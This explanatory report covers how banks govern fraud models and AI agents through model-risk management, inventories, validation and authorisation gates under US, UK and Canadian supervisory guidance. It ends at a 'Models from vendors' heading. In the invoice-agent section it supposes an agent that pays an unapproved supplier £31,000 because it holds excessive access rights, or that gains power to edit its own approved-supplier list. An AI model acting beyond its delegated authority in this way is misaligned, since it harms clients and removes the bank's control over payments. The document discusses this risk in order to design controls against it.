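# Model-Risk Management and Pre-Execution Authorisation of AI Systems in Banks

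## Models, decisions and actions in a bank

Banks run much of their business on estimates. Lenders estimate how likely a borrower is to default, card issuers estimate how likely a purchase is to be fraudulent, and compliance departments estimate how likely a series of transfers is to be money laundering. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, now produces many of these estimates, and some banks have started to use AI systems that also carry out tasks. Two main kinds of control limit the harm these models and systems can cause. In model-risk management, specialists test whether a model is sound enough for its intended use. Authorisation controls determine whether a particular payment, order or account change may go ahead. Banks also monitor transactions for suspicious patterns, mostly after the money has moved, and an ordinary payment is subject to all three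 controls.

### The path of one payment

Suppose a clerk at a wholesale company logs in to the company's bank and asks it to pay a supplier £18,400. (The figures are hypothetical, and banks differ in the order of the middle steps.) The bank first checks the clerk's login and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. It then checks the mandate, in which the company states who may move its money and up to what amount. The bank's systems confirm that the account holds enough and compare the names on the payment with sanctions lists.

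A model is a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Supervisors' definitions differ on borderline cases, which include some AI systems. The fraud model takes in the payment's amount and time, the device used, whether the payee is new and how the account is normally used. It returns a score, such as a 0.5% probability that the payment is fraudulent. This estimate does not affect the payment until the bank acts on it, and the bank could ignore it.

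A rule turns the model's output into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold, the score at which the output triggers an action such as a decline or an alert. The right threshold depends on costs outside the model. If the bank bears the whole loss from a fraud, and a phone call to the customer would always catch one, releasing the payment carries an expected loss of 0.005 × £18,400, or £92. If holding it for a call costs £25 in staff time and annoyance, the bank should hold it. A £200 payment with the same score carries an expected loss of £1, so the bank should release it. Under these assumptions, a hold is worthwhile when p × A > c, where p is the probability of fraud, A the amount and c the cost of a hold. The threshold on p is therefore c/A, or about 0.14% for the large payment and 12.5% for the small one.

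Real banks use more refined arithmetic, but this example shows the difference between a model's score and the decision based on it. The same score led to opposite decisions, and the model was equally accurate in both cases. Some errors in the model also leave the right decision unchanged. If the true probability of fraud on the £18,400 payment were half the estimate, the bank would still be right to hold it. At a quarter of the estimate, the expected loss would fall to £23, and holding the payment would no longer be worth the cost.

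The bank applies its rule at an authorisation gate, a control that allows, blocks, holds or escalates one action before it takes effect. The gate usually combines the score with the other facts the bank has collected, such as the mandate, the balance and the sanctions result.

If the gate allows the payment, the bank releases it by debiting the wholesaler's account and sending a message into a payment system. Before release, the bank can still change its decision, though this causes a delay. After release, recovering the money depends on another bank's cooperation and on the money still being in the payee's account. Settlement, in which the banks pay each other, normally happens across accounts at the central bank. In the UK, CHAPS, the high-value system, settles payments one at a time. Faster Payments, which handles everyday transfers, usually credits the payee within seconds, and the banks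 settle their net positions later, so the supplier may have spent the money before the two banks settle.

Hours or days later, the payment is checked again in transaction monitoring, the automated review of customers' transactions for signs of crime, usually after the bank has processed them. The system reviews the £18,400 alongside everything else the wholesaler has paid and received. This can reveal an unusual pattern, such as a year of similar payments to newly opened companies, even if the payment looks ordinary on its own. If the pattern crosses a threshold, the system alerts an investigator, who may report the customer to the authorities. Transaction monitoring often uses models too, so one payment can pass through several models.

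Auditors call a control preventive if it can stop a harmful event and detective if it finds the event afterwards. The gate is preventive, and transaction monitoring is mostly detective. A preventive control has to work within seconds and with little context, and every false alarm delays legitimate business. A detective control can use months of history but cannot bring the money back. Testing a model before the bank uses it is preventive in a looser sense, because it can keep a bad model out of service but does not check individual payments.

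### Who owns which control

Before the clerk logged in, developers had built the fraud model, and the bank had listed it in an inventory, had it tested and approved it for this use. Model-risk management (MRM) is the inventory, testing, approval and monitoring of models in use by which a bank limits harm from wrong or misused models. Its central part is validation, the critical testing of a model by people who are objective about it and have the standing to change its use. Standing matters as much as objectivity, because without it the bank could ignore a validator's objections. Validators approve a model for a purpose and do not see individual payments, such as the £18,400 one.

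Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes a risk, the second the independent risk and compliance functions that challenge it, and the third internal audit, which examines whether the other two do their jobs. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, an article from the consultancy, applies the scheme to AI. The first line owns each AI use and its risks, from design to incident management. The second-line MRM function writes the policy, keeps the inventory, decides which AI uses count as models and validates them independently. Many banks also have a central AI team that supplies shared tools and standards, which McKinsey places at "1.5". For the controls on the payment's path, the usual division looks roughly like this, though banks draw the lines differently:

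| Control | When it acts | Who usually runs it | Who usually challenges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model development and performance checks | Before and during use | First line: model developers and the business that uses the model | MRM |
| Validation | Before first use, then at intervals or after changes | Second line: MRM | Internal audit |
| Payment limits and authorisation gate | Before release | First line: payment operations, fraud team, technology | Operational risk and compliance |
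| Sanctions screening | Before release | Operations staff, to standards that compliance sets | Financial-crime compliance |
| Transaction monitoring | Mostly after processing | Financial-crime operations or compliance | Compliance (where operations runs it) and internal audit |

MRM has validated the model that produces the fraud score in this table, but the fraud team usually runs the gate that acts on the score.

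AI agents strain the arrangement further. Fewer than 30% of the European banks in McKinsey's survey had brought generative and agentic AI into their MRM frameworks. McKinsey has a commercial interest in this gap because it advises banks on the work, but the ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, sees a similar shift. In a February 2026 speech on the spread of AI beyond specialist modelling teams, it described AI as "no longer only about model risk in a narrow sense" and also listed operational, conduct and compliance risk.

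Firms and regulators also disagree about who should be held responsible when AI causes harm. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms. Firms more often preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

### AI agents and delegated authority

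An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out through tools, such as a payment interface. PYMNTS's *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders’ Risks From AI* describes such systems as working through many steps across several systems "with limited human intervention". The fraud model above produces a number, and a human-written rule turns that number into a decision. An agent can interpret a document, choose what to do about it and send the instruction in one run. No separate step then remains between estimate and action, where the bank used to apply its rule, unless the bank deliberately keeps a check there.

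The gate needs a statement of what the agent may do. Delegated authority is the set of actions, amounts, accounts and conditions within which a person or system may act for the bank. The idea is much older than AI. A branch manager who may approve loans up to a certain size, for example, holds delegated authority. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed agents in November 2026 and argued that neither delegation nor the risk that a delegate's aims diverge from the principal's is new. He did not call for new regulations. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, however, plans a dedicated framework that will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor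 practice for UK firms* (2026).

### How far banks use machine learning and agents

Cometa, in *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*, reports that 88% of significant institutions, the large euro-area banks under the ECB's direct supervision, use AI. The numbers are much smaller for particular uses. In notes published in November 2025 on workshops with 13 banks, the ECB counted ten that used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of the significant institutions that reported this use in production, and ten that used it for fraud detection, about 26% of those that reported that use. These figures imply that, out of a little over a hundred significant institutions, only about 15 had AI credit scoring in production and 38 had AI fraud detection. The conventional statistical scorecards that banks have used for decades to assess borrowers are also models.

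Worldwide surveys give higher figures, partly because they count trials. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 57% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. Its sample also included more fintechs (203) than traditional institutions (149).

Estimates for agents vary even more:

- In the Cambridge survey 52% of firms were adopting agentic AI, but 29% were still piloting it. Among traditional institutions the total was 45%.
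- In Hong Kong, a securities regulator's survey of 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates in July and August 2026 found 30% using agents and another 25% piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*.
- In the UK, 80% of firms had deployed agents by the time of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported.

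Much of the spread probably comes from differing definitions of an agent. The most common types in the UK survey were office-productivity and coding agents, which have little to do with the payment system. The EU's banking authority (EBA, 2025) found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, but this figure combines the two, so it does not show how many banks use agents.

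The UK survey has the most useful data on autonomy. It drew 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others, 105 of which included answers to the detailed questions on agents. Only 2% of those 105, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, meaning they could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. Commentators have mostly focused on that figure. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, interprets the results as evidence of caution about delegating significant authority. Consistent with that reading, most deployed agents only make recommendations.

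DIGIT also reports that 46% of firms had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules, a figure that matters more for authorisation controls. Another 22% figure covers agents that need human approval for certain actions, though firms could evidently report more than one kind. An agent that acts within rules may well do so without anyone reviewing each case, and its safety then depends on the rules and whatever enforces them. Legal 500 points out that the results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector, and according to Lewis Silkin, ten respondents supplied 43% of all the AI systems reported.

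These percentages are shares of firms. The available figures for shares of AI uses are older and give a different picture. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that one in 50 AI uses made fully autonomous decisions and that 55% involved some automated decision-making. These figures appear to come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey in which large general-purpose models made up only 17% of uses. So a good deal of automated decision-making in finance existed before agents became common, in systems where a rule acts on a score.

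### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose the wholesaler's bank offers it an AI agent that reads and pays supplier invoices. The agent opens each invoice as it arrives, extracts the supplier's name and account number, the amount and the due date, and sends a payment instruction through the bank's payment interface. Its delegated authority is limited to paying invoices of up to £25,000 from one account to suppliers on a list the wholesaler has approved.

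This goes further than most financial firms have gone. In the UK survey, no more than 9% expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Companies outside finance are closer to doing so. In a November 2026 study of large US companies, PYMNTS found that 46% of the leading third in AI use already applied AI to invoice processing and reconciliation, but only 20% of all companies would let agents complete tasks, with or without approval. EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders across business and government and found that 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions. Both surveys rely on self-reporting, and EY has a commercial interest because it sells consulting services. Still, corporate clients seem likely to want this kind of agent before most banks are comfortable running one.

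An AI agent that pays a client's invoices can misread an invoice or make a payment that nobody authorised, and these two faults are largely unrelated. Suppose an invoice for £31,000 arrives from a supplier that is not on the approved list. The agent reads every detail correctly, and the payment interface accepts its instruction because someone had given the agent the access rights of the client's whole finance department. Nobody authorised the payment, but a validator who tested how well the agent reads invoices would find no fault.

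In the other case, the invoice is for £1,840.00, but the agent misplaces the decimal point and instructs a payment of £18,400. The account is right, the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, so the payment meets every condition in the delegated authority, and the client pays ten times what it owes. A gate that checks only these conditions cannot distinguish this instruction from the clerk's genuine one for £18,400 on Tuesday morning. A gate that also compared invoices with purchase orders could stop the payment, but somebody would have had to think of that comparison beforehand.

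Banks therefore need to know how far controls on models and controls on actions can make up for each other's gaps. US supervisors are already asking about both. CNA, the Singapore news channel, reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that a central concern of bank examiners was whether AI systems exceed what they are meant to do or access. The examiners were pursuing this question of authority partly with existing model-risk frameworks.

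## Which systems model-risk guidance covers

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the letter from which US banks took their definition of a model for fifteen years. The two agencies' earlier publications had dealt mainly with validation, and SR 11-7 added the development, use and governance of models. It defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method, system or approach that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to produce quantitative estimates from data. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same guidance in 2017.

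On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls the same guidance Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, and the OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

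### The US definition since April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to that letter, defines a model as a "complex" method of producing quantitative estimates from input data with the help of theories from statistics, economics or finance. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies do not define it. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the definition no longer includes mathematical theories. It also drops "techniques" and "assumptions". Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, thinks the agencies wanted the guidance to cover fewer systems and to be clearer for banks that had been unsure what to count as a model.

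The agencies state in a footnote that their principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Without that footnote, the missing words could have left it unclear whether the guidance covers machine learning, because a program that finds patterns in millions of past loans uses statistical techniques but arguably doesn't apply a theory.

In the same footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both new and changing fast. They define neither term. They also exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and "deterministic rule-based processes and software" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A deterministic process always gives the same output for the same input.

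The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it uses many complex models or does business that a traditional community bank does not. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the guidance as applicable to all community banks, subject to those limits.

For banks of any size, SR 26-2 "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. However, in a footnote they reserve the power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

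### Five systems

Model-risk guidance clearly covers a gradient-boosted credit score. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The method is complex and statistical, and it produces a number, the estimated probability that a borrower will default. The scrutiny the model needs depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the output. A score that decides most applications for a large loan book needs rigorous oversight. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

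The guidance covers the fraud score on the wholesaler's payment for the same reasons, provided that a conventional machine-learning model produces it. If the bank instead used a language model to read the payment's details and return a probability, the number would serve the same purpose, but the exclusion of generative AI would seem to apply because it depends on the technology rather than the task.

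A fixed payment limit is outside. The software compares the amount with £25,000 and estimates nothing.

The new footnote also excludes chatbots built on language models, because they are generative AI. Under SR 11-7, a bank could have argued that such a chatbot was covered or that it wasn't, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word but the customer receives text. The exclusion does not extend to other models the chatbot uses, so a credit model that receives a customer's details from the chatbot is still covered.

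The invoice-paying agent falls outside the guidance because it is agentic, and would probably fall outside it anyway because it uses a language model. If the agent checks the bank's fraud score before paying, the guidance covers the score but not how the agent acts on it.

In the case of the misread invoice, then, SR 26-2 covers only the fraud score. It does not cover the agent that misplaced the decimal point, or the payment limit and supplier list that let the £18,400 through.

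### Gates made of rules

An authorisation gate consists largely of rules. The mandate check, the balance check, the payment limit and the supplier list each compare one fact with another and return a yes or a no. In the background to its guidance, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, gives a good reason to treat such rules differently from models. Any calculation that supports a business decision needs a test of whether the bank has implemented it correctly. A model's output is uncertain even if the code is perfect, because the model simplifies the world and learns from limited observations. Someone therefore also has to check that the model suits the decision and that its assumptions hold. For a payment limit of £25,000, submitting payments of £25,000 and £25,001 covers most of the testing needed.

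This reasoning gets weaker as the number of rules grows. Suppose a bank delays every payment to a new payee by a day, exempts payees on the client's approved list, and lets the client's software add names to that list. Each rule works as written, but together they allow an agent to add a payee and pay it immediately. Testing the rules one at a time would not reveal the problem, and in the US a bank's validators have no reason under SR 26-2 to look for it. Software testing or an operational-risk review may find it if the testers or reviewers think to try the combination.

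The threshold on a fraud score is a borderline case. The rule from the wholesaler's payment, hold if p × A > c, weighs an expected loss against a cost. That is economic reasoning, so the exclusion of rules with no economic theory behind them does not clearly apply. But the rule is only one multiplication and one comparison, which few people would call complex. Banks should probably review the threshold together with the fraud model, because the guidance also covers how a bank uses a model, and the agencies warn that a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Validators would then review the rules that act on a score, but not the rules that set the limits of an agent's delegated authority, which act on plain facts such as who is paying, how much and to whom.

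### What a bank still owes for an excluded system

The footnote excludes agents from the guidance, but banks still have to decide how to control them. For any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover, the agencies expect the bank's own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls. The general duties to obey the law and operate safely also still apply, because they do not depend on the definition of a model.

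According to CNA, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about vendors and subcontractors, human oversight, failure plans, and kill switches, which halt all of a system's further actions at once. CNA's unnamed sources said the examiners were gathering information and assessing practice, not trying to restrict particular uses. The examiners were relying on third-party and consumer-protection rules as well as on model-risk management. In November 2026 the OCC also gave its examiners a separate AI framework, which it considers "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the framework creates no new supervisory expectations.

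In April the agencies also promised a request for information, a formal call for comments that usually comes before any decision to write rules. It was to cover model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular, and the OCC wrote in its bulletin that it would come "in the near future". In June CNA still described it as planned, and there has been no clear sign of it since. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but that one concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

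### The United Kingdom and Canada

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), has applied since May 2024. Its definition of a model resembles the old American one, including the reference to mathematical theories, but is broader because it allows both the inputs and the output to be qualitative. A chatbot's answer could therefore count as a model's output. The statement applies to models "regardless of technology" and makes no exception for generative or agentic AI.

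The PRA also expects banks to consider whether to apply the relevant parts of model-risk management to rules and algorithms that are not models, if they are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. Simpler rules still need sound and clearly documented management controls. "Consider whether" is a weak demand, because a bank could consider it and decline. But the UK bank in the example of the delayed payee would have a reason to ask its model-risk staff about the whole set of rules, while its American counterpart would not.

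The PRA amended SS1/23 in April 2026, a few days after the American change, but the two changes have little in common. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amendments, shows one altered paragraph of SS1/23. The paragraph now makes clear that a bank need not meet the statement's expectations before it gets permission to use internal models, which are a bank's own models for calculating the capital it must hold. The bank has twelve months to comply after it first gets permission. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) calls this a clarification of existing policy, so the definition and the treatment of rules are unchanged.

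That permission also determines which firms must follow SS1/23. The PRA addresses it to banks, building societies and large investment firms that calculate capital with internal models. A bank that uses the regulator's standard formulas is not covered, even if it runs far more AI agents than a bank that is. The criterion made sense when a bank's most important models were the ones that set its capital, but it is a poor guide to which banks let software make payments.

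Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has taken the widest approach. The new version of its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and will cover all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The 2017 version covered only deposit-takers. E-23 defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. When firms asked OSFI to narrow this definition, it replied in its *Guideline E-23* letter on the draft comments that it had kept the definition broad on purpose and that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. Firms also asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as having ChatGPT summarise documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left firms to decide this through the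 risk rating that each model must have, which depends partly on the model's level of autonomy.

In July 2026 OSFI added a bulletin on generative and agentic AI. According to Mondaq's *Managing The AI Risks In The Financial Sector*, the bulletin applies existing guidelines on technology, resilience and third parties to these systems and draws attention to agents' access rights.

The three texts treat the five systems roughly as follows. Several of the British and Canadian entries are inferences from the definitions, because neither regulator works through these cases.

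| System | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted credit score | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Fraud score | Inside, unless generative AI produces it | Inside | Inside |
| Fixed payment limit | Outside | Not a model, but needs documented controls | Arguable; a bank could rate its model risk negligible |
| Chatbot built on a language model | Outside | Probably inside | Inside; the rating depends on the use |
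| Invoice-paying agent | Outside | Probably inside; treatment of prompts unsettled | Inside; autonomy counts towards the rating |

### The model inventory

A model inventory is a bank's register of its models, with enough information about each to manage its risk. The rest of model-risk management depends on the inventory, because validators cannot test a model they don't know about. The US agencies describe a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice. The PRA expects a firm-wide inventory that includes retired models and models under development, and that helps the bank see where one model relies on another.

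E-23 has the most detailed list of what a bank must record about its models. For every model it identifies, a bank must record six items, including an owner, a developer, a risk rating and whether the model came from a vendor. If the model's risk is more than negligible, the bank must add eleven more, including the version, the data sources, the approved uses, the known limitations, the other systems the model depends on and the date of the next review. This is easy for a fraud model, which might be recorded as version 4, trained on three years of payments, approved for outgoing business payments and due for its next review in March.

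It is hard to know what to list for the invoice-paying agent. The agent combines a language model, often supplied by a vendor, with a prompt, the written instructions that tell the model what to do. It also has tools, such as the payment interface, and may have a retrieval layer, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. An entry for the language model alone will not distinguish this agent from the chatbot that uses the same model, but if the bank lists every agent separately, it may describe that model in forty places. The question is open in the UK as well. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, a forum the Bank convenes, discussed how SS1/23 applies to prompts and retrieval layers.

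Some of the inventory fields also assume a model unlike a language model. The PRA wants the inventory to state a model's operating boundaries, which it defines as the range of the sample data that developers used to estimate the model's parameters. A bank knows this range for its own fraud model and can be suspicious of a payment far outside it. But it rarely knows what text a vendor used to train a language model, so it usually cannot tell whether an invoice is outside the range.

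Recording changes is harder than making the initial entry. A fraud model gets a new version number when somebody retrains it, but an agent can change while its language model stays the same. Suppose someone on the payments team deletes the sentence "Ask the client before paying an invoice much larger than this supplier's last one" from the agent's prompt because clients find the questions annoying. All seventeen of E-23's items could still be correct, but the agent will now pay the misread £18,400 invoice without asking. A new tool can matter even more. If the team lets the agent edit the list of approved suppliers, it changes the agent's effective authority without changing the model.

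OSFI expects a review when a bank modifies a model, and it counts changes to "supporting operational components" as modifications, which plausibly includes prompts and tools. A bank with 40 agents that changes each of them twice a month makes 960 changes a year. If each review takes one working day, the reviews would occupy more than four people full-time. The bank can review low-risk changes lightly. For models that keep learning in use, OSFI lets institutions set their own criteria for what counts as a material change, and a bank could do the same for agents. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, as the deleted sentence shows, so somebody would have to judge each change or run the agent through a standard set of invoices after every one.

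Vendors' updates introduce changes the bank did not choose. Firms asked OSFI for a grace period to validate such updates after they had gone live. OSFI declined, though it allows a policy of exceptions for limited and specific uses.

Banks had noticed the problem before the American exclusion. Heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies, brought together by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), concluded that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how they classified, inventoried, monitored and validated models. Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle* argues against a separate register for AI, because many systems mix conventional statistics with machine learning and these hybrids can be left out of both registers. Moody's advises banks on this work, but its point about hybrids is fair, and the agent that consults a fraud score is an example. A single register with extra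 fields for the prompt version, tools and access rights seems the most workable answer. The register would only record limits, such as an agent's authority to pay up to £25,000, so a bank would still need a gate to block payments above them.

### A gap or sensible restraint

Commentators disagree about whether the US agencies were right to leave AI agents out of the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the case that this is a gap, because bankers must now sort out agentic AI by themselves. The article cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence here because it is not specific to banks, and so few people used generative AI in 2021 that almost any later count would be a large percentage increase.

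The critics have a better argument in SR 26-2 itself. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", the kind of criticism expected of validators, for a credit-scoring model, which only produces a number, but not for an agent that can send money. A bank can 
give its agents the same treatment, but the banks most likely to do so are those that already take the risk seriously.

On the other side, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isnt a license for inaction* defends the exclusion because the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, but insists that banks must still govern these tools. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a post from a foundation for open-source software in finance, also denies that the agencies are retreating. It argues that the exclusion gives the industry a chance to shape what comes next through the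 promised request for information.

The argument from speed is weaker because SR 26-2 is not a fixed framework. Each bank adapts its general principles to its own risks, and nobody can enforce them, so including agents would have required very little of banks. A narrower defence of the exclusion is that much of the guidance concerns comparing estimates with outcomes, and a bank whose agent passed those tests might take this as proof that the agent was safe to use for payments. The FINOS argument was reasonable in the spring, but it depends on the request for information arriving while banks are still deciding how to build their agents.

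Experience abroad gives the critics some support. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants called SS1/23 a pragmatic help in adopting AI responsibly, and that most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. The Bank's deputy governors, Breeden and Woods, reported similar views to the Chancellor in April 2026, along with support for changing risk-management practice as firms adopt more complex AI. So a wide definition has not obviously stopped British banks from using AI. This evidence is weak, because firms have reasons not to criticise rules in front of the regulator that wrote them, and few yet let agents take actions as consequential as paying an invoice. Canadian institutions will provide a harder test after May 2027, when they must give each agent a risk rating and keep its inventory entry up to date.

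## How a machine learning model is validated, and what a pass shows

Once a bank has listed a model in its inventory, it has to decide how rigorously to test it. When developers at the wholesaler's bank build a new version of the fraud model for outgoing business payments, validators examine the developers' evidence, rerun some of their tests and look for conditions in which the model fails. The PRA divides this work into a review of the model's suitability and conceptual soundness, a check that the bank has implemented it correctly, and continued testing while it is in use. Banks differ in who can stop a model, so the last column below describes a common arrangement.

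| Step | Evidence it produces | Who can usually stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality rating | A rating with reasons, which sets the depth of the later tests | MRM, by rejecting a rating that is too low |
| Conceptual soundness | A written critique of the design, inputs and assumptions | Validators, by returning the model to its developers |
| Data checks | Comparisons with source systems, counts of missing values, a review of the labels | Validators |
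| Implementation check | Outputs of the live code beside those of a separate calculation | Validators or the technology team |
| Outcomes analysis | Measures of accuracy on cases that the developers did not use | Validators |
| Approval | A decision, a list of findings and conditions of use | The approving committee or executive |
| Monitoring | Regular reports against preset limits | The model's owner, or MRM if the owner does not act |

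### Design, data and code

The fraud model scores every outgoing business payment, so the bank will rate it as highly material. The Federal Reserve treats materiality as separate from inherent risk, which depends on a model's complexity, assumptions and data. An elaborate model can therefore be immaterial if hardly anyone uses it.

Validators cannot derive a gradient-boosted fraud model from a theory of fraud. The Federal Reserve accepts that comparing a model with others, or measuring how each input affects the score, may be more practical. These checks can expose an input that reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. For example, the training data might record whether the client phoned the fraud desk that week. Clients often phone because of a fraud, so the field predicts past frauds very well, but it is usually empty when the bank has to decide on a new payment. A model that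 relied on this field would do very well in testing but badly in use.

The data checks also cover the labels, which mark each past payment as fraudulent or genuine. If nobody noticed a fraud, the bank has probably labelled the payment genuine. Credit models have a worse problem, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Validators usually can't fix these problems, but they can record them as limitations and restrict the model's use.

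In the implementation check, validators compare the live software with the specification. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) uses a synthetic credit scorecard with deliberate mismatches between the two. The scorecard uses credit utilisation, the share of a credit limit that a borrower has drawn, and approves scores of 550 or more. In one version, the live code has a weight of +0.7 where the specification has −0.4, so a borrower at 90% utilisation scores 561 instead of 536 and is approved when the bank meant to decline them.

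In another version, the code puts borrowers at exactly 80% in the wrong band. This understates their probability of default by 4.6 percentage points, but they fall short of the 550 cutoff either way, so a validator who compared only the decisions would miss the error. The error would matter if the bank lowered its cutoff or used the probability to set interest rates.

### Discrimination, calibration and approval

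Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Validators prefer cases the developers did not use, ideally from a later period because fraudsters change their methods.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank bad cases above good ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of frauds caught against the share of genuine payments flagged as the flagging threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two frauds score 0.9% and 0.3%, and three genuine payments score 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, the fraud scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

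Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among payments that score 0.5%, about five in every thousand should be fraudulent. A model can rank payments well and still be badly calibrated. If a programming error divided every fraud score by four, the AUC would not change, but the bank would release the £18,400 payment that it should have held.

Ahmadi Achachlouei's scorecard also has a calibration fault. The developer's note describes calibration as acceptable, but in one group 45 borrowers defaulted when 20 were expected to, far more than chance would normally explain. The portfolio total can hide such a group if other borrowers default less often than predicted, so validators need to test the groups separately.

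The approving committee then accepts the model, rejects it or accepts it with conditions. It might approve the fraud model for outgoing business payments only, with a monthly calibration report. In urgent cases the Federal Reserve allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with extra attention to its limitations and with controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The agencies give the rigour of the review more weight than the bank's organisational structure, but they still want independent challengers. The PRA's *Overview of the principles* similarly calls for "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge".

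### Monitoring and the population stability index

Outcomes arrive late. A client may take weeks to report a fraud, and a loan may take years to default. Banks therefore also monitor the scores themselves, which are available at once. The common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current spread of scores with the spread at development:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of cases in a score band, a is the actual share, and the sum runs over all bands. Under the usual reading, given in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one.

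Suppose the bank expected 90% of payments in the low-score band and 10% in the high-score band, and the shares are now 80% and 20%. The low band adds (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.012, to the population stability index (PSI). The high band adds (0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.069. The PSI is about 0.08, below the common alarm threshold of 0.1, although the high band's share has doubled. If the fraud team phones the client about every payment in that band, it now makes 2,000 calls for every 10,000 payments instead of 1,000.

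The fixed limits can also raise false alarms. The same review cites work showing that the proper critical values depend on the sample size and the number of groups. With ten equal bands and only 100 payments, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, which is higher than the PSI from the real doubling. If one band is empty in one of the two samples, the PSI is infinite. A bank concerned about the high-score band should also track that band's share directly.

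No version of the index can replace outcomes analysis. If fraudsters learn to make their payments look ordinary, the spread of scores may hardly change while the model misses more fraud. According to Ankura's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, many banks have treated validation as an annual event, and the new guidance ties monitoring more explicitly to changes in products, portfolios and markets. Ankura has a commercial interest here because it sells help with this work, but an annual test is too infrequent to keep up with changes in fraud.

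### Models from vendors

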